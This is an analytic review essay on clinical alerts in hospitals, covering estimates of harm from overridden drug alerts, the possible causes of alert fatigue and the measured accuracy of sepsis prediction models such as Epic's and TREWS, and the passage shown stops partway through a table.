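The best-known estimate of national harm comes from Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events*. They started with about 1.6 million medication orders for 40,990 adult inpatients at the Brigham, scaled up to all US hospitals using national data for 2014, and then multiplied by a series of rates from published studies. The table shows the main version of their estimate and the rate each step implies.

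| Step | National estimate | Implied rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adult hospital stays | 29.7 million | |
| Medication orders | 1.07 billion | 36 per stay |
| Alerts | 78.8 million | 7.4 per 100 orders |
| Inappropriate overrides | 5.5 million | 7.0 per 100 alerts |
| ADEs | 196,600 | 3.6 per 100 inappropriate overrides |
| Cost of treatment | $871 million to $1.8 billion | $4,400 to $9,200 per ADE |

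The number of orders matters least. Slight and colleagues used three regression models to extrapolate from the Brigham's data, and their estimates of the number of alerts ranged only from 75.1 to 78.8 million.

The next rate, alerts per order, depends on the software. When the Brigham replaced its own system with a commercial one in 2015, alerts rose about fivefold. In intensive care, overrides rose from 1,030 to 5,535, according to *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (2017). The later rates would change too, because most of the extra alerts were probably irrelevant and overriding them does no harm. Holding those rates constant would make the estimated number of injuries rise fivefold along with the alerts. Multiplying rates from hospitals with different software can therefore give a badly wrong total, even if each rate was correct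 for its own hospital.

The share of alerts that clinicians wrongly override has a much larger effect on the national estimate. Slight and colleagues' figures imply a share of 7%. In the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts, and about 40% of those overrides were wrong, which implies a share of 29%. Using 29% instead of 7% raises the estimate from 196,600 injuries to more than 800,000.

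The injury rate is just as uncertain. The dose study found one injury among 159 inappropriate overrides, including those for orders that never reached the patient. That rate would reduce the national total to about 35,000. The kidney study's rate of four in 99 would raise it slightly, to about 220,000. Neither rate is clearly better than the one Slight and colleagues used, and both are based on very few injuries.

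National totals give a rough check on these estimates. *Adverse Drug Events in U.S. Hospitals, 2010 Versus 2014* (Weiss, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate of 1.6 million ADEs in US hospitals in 2010, including injuries from drugs taken correctly. The original estimate of 196,600 ADEs from wrongly dismissed alerts would be about one in eight of these, which is possible. The version with more than 800,000 would be half, which is hard to believe. The kidney study team put preventable ADEs at nearly 400,000 a year, and even the original estimate would be about half of that.

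The cost estimate also treats every injury after an inappropriate override as preventable. But injuries follow appropriate overrides too, so better decisions could prevent at most the difference between the two rates. In the study by Edrees and colleagues, the injury rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones. If the same ratio held nationally, at most about 107,000 of the 196,600 injuries would be preventable.

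Slight and colleagues estimate that clinicians and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours answering the alerts, or eight seconds per alert, at a cost of $16.9 million. The estimate leaves out harm that occurs when a clinician who has just answered several pointless alerts misses an important one, so it probably understates the burden of the alerts.

### Would heeding the alert have prevented the injury?

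These studies compared inappropriate overrides with appropriate ones, and the patients in those two groups differed from the start. None compared patients whose doctors overrode an alert with similar patients whose doctors heeded it, which is the comparison one would use to find out whether an override caused harm.

Some of the difference comes from the criteria. In the intensive care study, the pharmacists could consider a patient's baseline QTc when they judged an override. Suppose one patient has a baseline QTc of 420 milliseconds and another has 490, and both receive haloperidol, a drug for agitation that can lengthen the QTc. The pharmacists are more likely to call the second patient's override inappropriate, and that patient is also more likely to pass 500, the researchers' threshold for an ADE. A drop in potassium might take that patient past 500 even if the doctor cancelled the haloperidol.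 The researchers adjusted their results for age, sex and a score of organ failure, but not for baseline QTc.

The study's figures on length of stay also suggest that the groups differed. Patients with inappropriate overrides stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer, after the same adjustments. Only about 13 in 100 inappropriate overrides that reached the patient led to an ADE. For these injuries to explain the longer stays, each would have had to add about 17 days, which is implausible when most were QTc readings. More likely, sicker patients stay longer and receive more drugs, which gives their doctors more chances to override an alert inappropriately.

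Heeding an alert can also harm patients. If a doctor cancels haloperidol, the patient is still agitated and may pull out a breathing tube or need another sedative with its own risks. These studies, like most reviews of overrides, did not count such harm. It is often safer to keep the drug and monitor the patient, and many clinicians who overrode alerts recorded "will monitor" as their reason.

Some individual cases give stronger evidence that an override caused harm. In the dose study, the only injury after an inappropriate override involved cefepime, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. The patient had an acute kidney injury, and the dose exceeded the hospital's guidelines for that condition. The patient's mental state changed, and the doctors switched to another antibiotic. Illness could also have caused the confusion, and the reviewers rated the drug's role as only possible. But confusion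 is a known effect of too much cefepime, and the doctor could have heeded the alert by lowering the dose and continuing the treatment. Better responses to kidney-dose alerts would probably prevent the most harm, provided the alerts are correct.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports on a randomized trial led by Amsterdam UMC in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched in random order to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Five had previously used a wider range of interaction alerts. Among 9,887 patients, high-risk combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 doses given. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval, 5% to 18%).

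The trial shows that alerts can change what patients receive, which the Boston studies could not show. But its main outcome was the number of risky combinations, most of which injure no one. If injuries followed 5% of them, a 12% reduction would prevent about six injuries for every 1,000 combinations that patients would otherwise have received. Healthcare Purchasing News also reports better monitoring when doctors could not avoid a combination, and shorter stays in intensive care. The shorter stays are encouraging, but a 12% change in risky combinations seems too small to explain much of the difference. In its summary of the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, PSNet had concluded that medication alerts had yet to improve clinical outcomes. The Dutch result weakens that conclusion, but overturning it would require a trial that counted injuries.

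## Why clinicians stop attending to alerts

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates. The term means paying less attention to alerts, including important ones, after receiving many alerts or irrelevant ones, but researchers disagree about what causes it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two mechanisms that are often both called alert fatigue. In overload, clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental effort to sort. In desensitization, they respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it before.

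Two more explanations concern the quality of the alerts. Clinicians may learn to distrust software that is often wrong, and then ignore it even when it is right. Or they may reasonably decide that a kind of alert is too rarely right to be worth acting on, in which case there is nothing wrong with their attention. The four explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Responses fall when | Responses recover with |
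|---|---|---|
| Overload | Several alerts or tasks arrive together | Fewer alerts or a quieter shift |
| Desensitization | The same alert keeps appearing, even if it is usually right | A new alert, or a new look for the old one |
| Learned distrust | Earlier alerts were false | A long run of true alerts |
| Reasonable discounting | Alerts of that kind are rarely right, or the danger is small | Better alerts, or a way to spot the true ones |

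Changing an alert's colors and layout may get desensitized doctors to notice it again, but it will help little if they ignore the alert because it is nearly always wrong.

### When heeding an alert pays

Suppose a doctor must either heed an alert or dismiss it, with no chance to check first. Heeding a true alert gains B, the value of the harm avoided. Heeding a false one costs C, perhaps a delay or a switch to a less suitable drug. Dismissing an alert counts as zero. If p is the PPV, the share of alerts that are true, the average gain from heeding is

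pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero only when

p > C / (B + C)

If B is 20 and C is 1, the threshold PPV is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At a PPV of 3%, heeding 100 alerts gains 3 × 20 = 60 from the true alerts and loses 97 × 1 = 97 from the false ones, a net loss of 37. At a PPV of 10%, it gains 200 and loses 90, a net gain of 110.

The threshold depends on the stakes. It is about 1% if B is 100 times C, and about 17% if B is only five times C. A Boston hospital clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* made the same point: "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable." In the Seoul emergency department, 7.3% of the reviewed alerts were relevant, so doctors there should have heeded every alert if B was 20 times C, and dismissed every alert if B was five times C.

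A doctor who can't tell true alerts from false ones at a glance has to treat them all alike. If 10 kidney alerts, three of them true, appear in the same window design as 90 false duplicate-drug alerts, the PPV of the whole set is 3%. With B at 20 and C at 1, heeding all 100 would gain 60 and lose 97, so the doctor does best to dismiss them all, including the three true ones. If the kidney alerts looked different, she would heed only those 10, gaining 60 and losing 7.

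She could also stop and check each alert. If checking takes effort R and always gives the right answer, it gains pB − R per alert, so it beats dismissing when p is above R/B. When a glance at the window is enough, R might be 0.1, and checking is worthwhile if more than one alert in 200 is true. When she has to open the chart and look through old test results, R might be 1, and the PPV would have to exceed 5%, which is no lower than the threshold for heeding alerts blindly. In practice, the doctor has to make the effort immediately, while any benefit goes to the patient later. A doctor in a hurry may therefore demand a higher PPV than the patient would want.

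A randomized trial of 2,140 drug interaction alerts in primary care offers some evidence that discounting alerts can be reasonable. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 studies, reports that doctors in the trial were less likely to accept an alert when it displayed a low potassium level. The reviewers found this surprising because alerts tailored to the patient are usually accepted more often. But a patient with low potassium is at less risk from drugs that raise it, so overriding more of those alerts may well have been right.

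People don't always follow the threshold, though. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may instead match probabilities, responding to alerts about as often as alerts prove correct. With a PPV of 10%, they would heed about one alert in ten. If they picked 10 of 100 alerts at random, they would on average catch one true alert and gain 20 − 9 = 11, compared with 110 for heeding all 100. Clinicians who discounted alerts reasonably but could not tell true alerts from false ones would heed all of them or none, so a response rate that closely tracks the PPV suggests learned distrust.

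### The number of alerts in a visit

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitization as explanations, using records from a network of community health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 primary care clinicians in the network received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

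Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% confidence interval, 18% to 40%). The number of visits per year made no detectable difference to acceptance, so a heavy workload alone did not seem to explain the decline.

A 30% drop in the acceptance rate is roughly what we would expect if clinicians had time for a fixed number of reminders per visit. A clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts an average of 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers her acceptance rate by 30%, to 14%, she accepts 0.56. On these figures, the extra reminder does not increase the number she accepts, and it may displace something more useful.

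But the analysis compared different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. In the same data, clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 91% higher for each extra drug alert they received per visit, which is hard to explain by overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as having many patients on several medicines. A similar factor could account for part of the 30% drop.

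About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated ones the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was 10% lower (95% confidence interval, 5% to 14%) for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Part of this difference could arise even if clinicians responded to new reminders exactly as before, because they may accept repeats less often. If they never accepted repeats, an increase in repeats from 26% to 31% of reminders would lower the average acceptance rate by about 7%. They did accept some, so the actual effect would be smaller. The rest may reflect lost attention or differences between clinicians.

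After clinicians overrode a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. These overrides look reflexive, but they may also reflect consistent judgment. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to change that decision if nothing else has changed. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* cites conflicting results from two other studies. The odds of acceptance for repeated alerts were 30% higher in one and 97% lower in the other.

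A link between the number of alerts and mistakes would be stronger evidence for overload than a link between alerts and overrides, since an override can be correct. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of warfarin interaction alerts in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time. They also cite a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which the odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41% for each extra message per week. However, the 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. That is weak evidence against overload, because the hospitals also differed in their software and in how relevant their alerts were.

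### Responses over months and years

If clinicians become desensitized to an alert, it should work best when it is new. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, tested this with an alert that asked doctors to consider a patient for a clinical trial. They randomly assigned 178 physicians to receive the alert and followed them for 36 weeks. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period, but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

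Health Data Management's *Study*, a news report on the research, supplies details that explain the figure. Each period lasted two weeks, and responses began at about 50%. A relative fall of 2.7% every two weeks would take 50% to about 31% by the end, close to the 35% that the researchers observed. (Ancker and colleagues give the decline as 2.7% per week, which would have taken it to about 19%.)

Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. Desensitization could explain both declines, but so could a shrinking supply of suitable patients. Physicians may have referred the obvious candidates early, leaving patients who had already refused or did not qualify. Random assignment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the declines come from comparing the same physicians at different times.

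Ancker and colleagues looked for this desensitization in six newly introduced reminders and found little sign of it. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and more of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. The clinicians were also receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year already, so a new one may have looked like all the others from its first day.

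The longest record is in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022), which followed a single passive alert at UCLA Health in Los Angeles through 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. It offered buttons for adding a diagnosis, opening guidance, or recording that the patient was in treatment, had a referral or had declined help. Clicking any of them counted as a response.

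Until early 2019, physicians responded in 50% to 60% of visits. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses declined gradually over many months, as the physicians' total exposure to alerts built up. If overload were the only cause, we would expect a sudden drop instead. The table shows the response rates after adjustment for differences between physicians and patients.

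| Alerts the physician saw in the previous 90 days | Response rate |
|---|---:|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

The number of competing alerts in the same visit mattered less. Physicians responded in 35% of visits with no other alert and 30% of visits with three or more. Competing alerts made a clear difference only for physicians in the two middle rows of the table. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians with few recent alerts could handle several at once, while those with the most had already stopped responding to most alerts.

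The results were similar when the researchers compared each physician's visits only with that physician's other visits, so the decline was not just due to unresponsive physicians receiving more alerts. But the model did not adjust for the date. Exposure rose and responses fell over the same period, so any other change after mid-2019 could be mistaken for an effect of exposure. Fatigue is a more plausible explanation because the decline began before the two most obvious alternative causes, a major software upgrade in November 2019 and California's pandemic shutdown in March 2020.

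Even if exposure was the cause, counting alerts can't separate desensitization from learned distrust, because the 90-day total included every kind of reminder, useful or not. Physicians also remained somewhat selective. They responded more often when the depression score was higher and less often when depression was already on the patient's problem list, which made the alert less likely to contain new information.

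### What junior doctors describe

Logs record what clinicians clicked but not whether they read the alert, so researchers have to ask them. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors from 10 Australian hospital sites. The doctors said they sometimes did not notice an alert at all, and sometimes recognized it from its title or layout and closed it without reading the rest. When they did read an alert properly, they sometimes found it slow and tiring to work out what it meant and what to do.

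Only the last of these consistently felt like fatigue. Doctors who closed alerts on sight often considered this efficient, and one compared it to "whack-a-mole". One doctor said allergy and interaction alerts often looked alike and took longer to tell apart. A doctor who recognizes the window but doesn't read the warning may therefore dismiss a serious allergy as a familiar interaction. Newton and colleagues also suggest that doctors who find an alert exhausting to interpret may eventually start closing it unread.

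The interviews partly support every explanation. On desensitization, one doctor described how a new color or typeface stops attracting attention after the alert has appeared 20 times in a day. Some began reading alerts again after making a mistake, but later went back to clicking through them automatically. On distrust, one compared repeated alerts to the boy who cried wolf, and several had become suspicious of alerts in general. Few blamed the number of alerts alone. Interviewees complained about the number when alerts were irrelevant or repetitive, or when many arrived at once, on top of pagers, emails, phone calls and messages.

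Doctors also learned from each other to ignore alerts. New arrivals watched colleagues click through them with visible irritation and concluded that this was normal. A doctor can therefore pick up the habit before she has seen enough alerts to be tired of them or to know how often they are wrong. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could also assume that someone else would deal with it.

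Interviews with twenty volunteers can't show how common any of this is, and they miss alerts the doctors never noticed. The researchers also did not compare the interviews with records of the doctors' clicks. However, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on monitors that patients wear on the ward, found similar evidence of distrust. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Several linked frequent false alarms to reduced responsiveness, and in some cases staff deliberately switched off or avoided the alarms.

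### Hours on shift

The junior doctors in Newton's study reported more fatigue on after-hours shifts, late at night and at the end of a shift. They also mentioned the start of a shift, when they did not yet know enough about the patients to respond well to alerts. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a small hospital study, found that the odds of accepting an alert at night were about half those during the day. The estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.91) because doctors accepted only about 130 of the study's 3,064 alerts.

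A recent trial measured how doctors' use of an AI tool changed hour by hour during a shift. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which appeared in Nature Medicine. The tool, SHAKED, is a decision support system built on several large language models. Researchers tested it for four weeks in a busy emergency department, where one unit had the tool and a parallel unit worked as usual. Together, the two units treated 1,138 patients.

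With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). A physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later. Use also fell during the study, from 68% to 30%.

Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, so distrust after false alarms is an unlikely explanation. Yesil blames tiredness, but the work also changes during a shift, as physicians spend more time following up and handing over patients they have already assessed. The odds ratio does not separate these two explanations. Physicians may also have reasonably discounted the suggestions, since even an accurate one has little value to someone who would have done the same thing anyway, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The odds of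 physicians using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they chose the cases where they expected it to help.

Physicians also had to open SHAKED themselves, so ignoring it took no effort, whereas ignoring an interruptive alert takes a click. The hourly decline in its use may therefore be steeper than the decline in responses to a pop-up.

### Measuring alert fatigue

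Researchers can't easily compare these explanations without a way to measure fatigue. Ray and colleagues searched for one in 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Only one review gave an operational definition, meaning a stated criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, and its criterion was the number of alerts. That number measures a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself, because whether clinicians keep reading alerts may also depend on how useful the alerts are.

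A high override rate is also a poor measure of fatigue. The attentive clinicians at the hypothetical Hospital A overrode 90% of their alerts because most were irrelevant. Fatigue is also a decline in attention over time, which a single rate can't show. If clinicians override 90% of alerts in the first week and 90% two years later, the rate is no evidence that their attention has declined.

Comparing override rates across types of alert is more informative. Ray and colleagues argue that clinicians with alert fatigue would override all types at similarly high rates, regardless of relevance. Clinicians in the Boston intensive care units overrode very few age alerts but most alerts of every other type, so they were evidently still telling alerts apart, at least by type. Similar rates across types would not prove fatigue either, since all the types might be equally poor.

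Response time is just as ambiguous. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* cites a study in which clinicians closed most alerts in less than three seconds. Three seconds is too short to check a chart, but it may be long enough to recognize a familiar warning about a drug combination the patient has taken for years. Newton and colleagues add that a slow response can reflect either careful thought or a confusing alert, and they recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as timing them.

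Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after adjustment for other influences. They acknowledge that the definition is untested. Usefully, it does not count correct overrides as evidence of fatigue. But it requires a baseline from before the fatigue set in, which is difficult to obtain in a hospital where clinicians have been clicking through alerts for ten years.

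The rate of appropriate responses is also a poor measure of fatigue when most alerts are irrelevant. If the physicians in Seoul had dismissed every alert without reading it, their rate would have fallen by little more than one percentage point. Hospitals would detect fatigue much better if they calculated the rate only for relevant alerts.

Detecting a decline in correct responses to relevant alerts would take a lot of chart review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, a hospital would need about 80 relevant alerts in each period. If relevant alerts were as rare as in Seoul, reviewers would have to read about 1,100 charts per period. A hospital could avoid most of that work by tracking one alert with a clear trigger. The UCLA depression alert is a good candidate because nearly every patient who sets it off needs some response, and its buttons cover most reasonable responses.

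## Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Responses to a sepsis alert are harder to track than responses to the UCLA depression alert, because nobody can be certain whether a sepsis alert is correct when it fires. No single test detects sepsis, so doctors infer it from signs of infection and failing organs. These signs may be faint in the early hours, when treatment helps most. If a doctor dismisses an alert at 2 p.m. and the patient is plainly septic by 9 p.m., the doctor may have missed an early case or correctly judged that the patient did not yet have sepsis.

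Sepsis software often recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and its alerts don't block orders. Overriding an alert therefore means dismissing it or leaving it unanswered and continuing the patient's care as before. Alert logs are an unreliable record of overrides because they can show an unanswered alert when a doctor went straight to the bedside and started antibiotics without opening it, and a response when she only opened the alert, clicked a button and moved on.

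### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient to estimate the risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations.

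The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The 843 it caught made up 12% of the flagged hospitalizations, which is its positive predictive value (PPV). Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so about one flagged hospitalization in 38 involved a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

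Epic had reported much better accuracy. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the dispute to how sepsis and its onset are defined. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began.

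### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organizations were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

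*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. This is Andrew Wong again, not the Wong of the Boston intensive care studies. For each health system, the researchers picked the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

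| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity per encounter | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1 on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. But even at the best of the four sites, about three in four patients that version 2 flagged did not develop sepsis.

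The Michigan figure shows why. PPV follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of encounters with sepsis):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

= (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 13%

In 1,000 Michigan encounters, 41 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them. It also raises false alarms for 163 (17%) of the other 959. A model that caught all 41 would have a PPV of only 20% at that false alarm rate. Halving the false alarm rate, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise the PPV to 23%.

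Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, a Cleveland safety-net hospital, as at Michigan, yet the PPV was higher because the model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis. Shorter visits probably helped keep that rate low. The median patient received 11 scores at MetroHealth and 93 at Michigan, so Michigan patients had many more chances to cross the threshold. Wong and colleagues add that the model seems better at detecting infections present on arrival than those that develop in hospital, which are more complex.

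The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who became septic in the first hour with no blood count available, because version 2 is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model gave advance warning of about 42% of cases there.

### One patient, many predictions

The last row of the table is much lower than the row above it because the two rows use different definitions of a true alert. Per encounter, an alert counts as true if the patient develops sepsis at any later time in the stay. Per prediction, every 15-minute score is judged separately, and a high score counts as true only if sepsis begins within the next four hours.

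Suppose a patient's score stays above the threshold from noon on Monday until she becomes septic at noon on Wednesday. This is one true alert if alerts are counted per encounter. If each prediction is counted separately, she has 192 high scores, and 176 of them are false because only the last 16 fall within the four hours before sepsis.

The best measure for a hospital depends on what it wants staff to do. If they will put the patient on a watch list, it matters whether she becomes septic at any point in her stay, and one in every four to eight high scores correctly predicts that. If they must drop other work and examine her now, the four-hour figures are more relevant, and one in every 24 to 69 high scores is correct. By the heeding threshold in the previous section, a PPV of 13% justifies a response if the benefit of catching a case is about seven times the harm of a false alarm. At a PPV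 of 2%, the benefit would have to be 49 times the harm.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated Epic's sepsis model both per patient and per prediction at Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals around Boston. They used the general version of the model, without local tuning, and staff could not see its scores. Across 31,951 hospitalizations, at Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the positive predictive value per patient was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

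For the second calculation, at each hour of a stay from the second hour on, the team took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The PPV fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

Part of that fall comes from a flaw in the usual method. The per-patient calculation used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore didn't count false alarms early in a septic patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to have shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with sepsis), which leaves less time for a false alarm.

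The 0.62 is also well below the per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found over four hours. Local tuning may explain some of the gap. The Tufts team also calculated performance for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which excludes the model's ability to tell a new arrival from someone on the fourth day of a stay, a distinction doctors can make without software.

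### Why silencing repeat alerts can backfire

Hospitals seldom let software send an alert about the same patient every 15 minutes. They commonly silence repeats for several hours after an alert, which removes both true and false repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found far fewer alerts, but the positive predictive value stayed low.

At Tufts, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the measured AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues attribute the drop to early false alerts in patients who later become septic. The rule removes many true alerts and leaves many of the false ones. Suppose an alert fires at 6 a.m. for a patient who becomes septic at 3 p.m. It counts as false because sepsis is nine hours away. Hourly checks from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m. would then produce eight true alerts, but silencing blocks any alert until 2 p.m.,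 an hour before onset. A patient who crosses the threshold only briefly and never becomes septic still produces a false alert, because there are no repeats to silence.

Silencing alerts does not change the score itself, and the AUROC does not account for what staff remember. A nurse who examined the patient at 6 a.m. may watch her closely all morning. Silencing does the most harm if a doctor examines the patient at 6 a.m., finds nothing, dismisses the alert and assumes that the software will alert again if she gets worse. A hospital could reduce that risk by ending the silencing early when the score rises well above the level that triggered the first alert.

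### Three definitions of sepsis

Whether an alert counts as correct also depends on which definition of sepsis a hospital uses. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals for almost six months in 2024, covering 198,494 encounters. They checked the same scores against three definitions. Sepsis-3, the usual research definition and the one used to train the model, requires suspected infection and organ dysfunction. SEP-1 is the basis for US hospital quality reports. The Adult Sepsis Event is a surveillance definition that requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

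| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its positive predictive value was higher under Sepsis-3, mostly because more than twice as many patients met that definition. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions could each report an accurate figure for the same software and still appear to contradict each other, as Epic and Michigan did over version 1.

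At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, 21% of all encounters would have triggered an alert. Raising the threshold reduces that share, but Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which most alerts were true. The model also performed worst in intensive care, where patients were sickest and nearly everyone has abnormal results. Its AUROC over eight hours was 0.76 there, compared with 0.82 on wards and 0.90 in emergency departments.

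Sepsis-3 also makes overrides hard to judge, because researchers identify suspected infection from clinicians' own orders for cultures and antibiotics. If a doctor responds to an alert by ordering both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may meet the definition, and the alert then counts as true. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and never treats the infection, the patient does not meet the definition, and the override counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They found that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 went live, which suggests that the new alerts did not greatly inflate the number of cases, but all four systems were already using version 1 alerts.

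A model is useful only if it alerts the doctor before she has recognized the problem. Version 2 does this better than its predecessor. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among correctly flagged patients, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, for scores from before the first lactate order, but no drop for scores from before cultures or antibiotics.

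### TREWS and prompt confirmation

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) provides the best records of what clinicians do with sepsis alerts. Johns Hopkins installed it in five hospitals starting in 2018. The alert is a passive icon in the patient list. A clinician who clicks on it sees the factors behind the score and records whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and flagged 31,591 of them, including 82% of those that researchers later classified as sepsis. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. If dismissed and unanswered alerts both count as overrides, the override rate was 66%, below the 80% to 90% typical for drug interaction alerts.

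The published figures also allow a rough check on the clinicians' judgment. Counts marked "about" follow from rounded percentages.

| | Later classified as sepsis | Not classified as sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |

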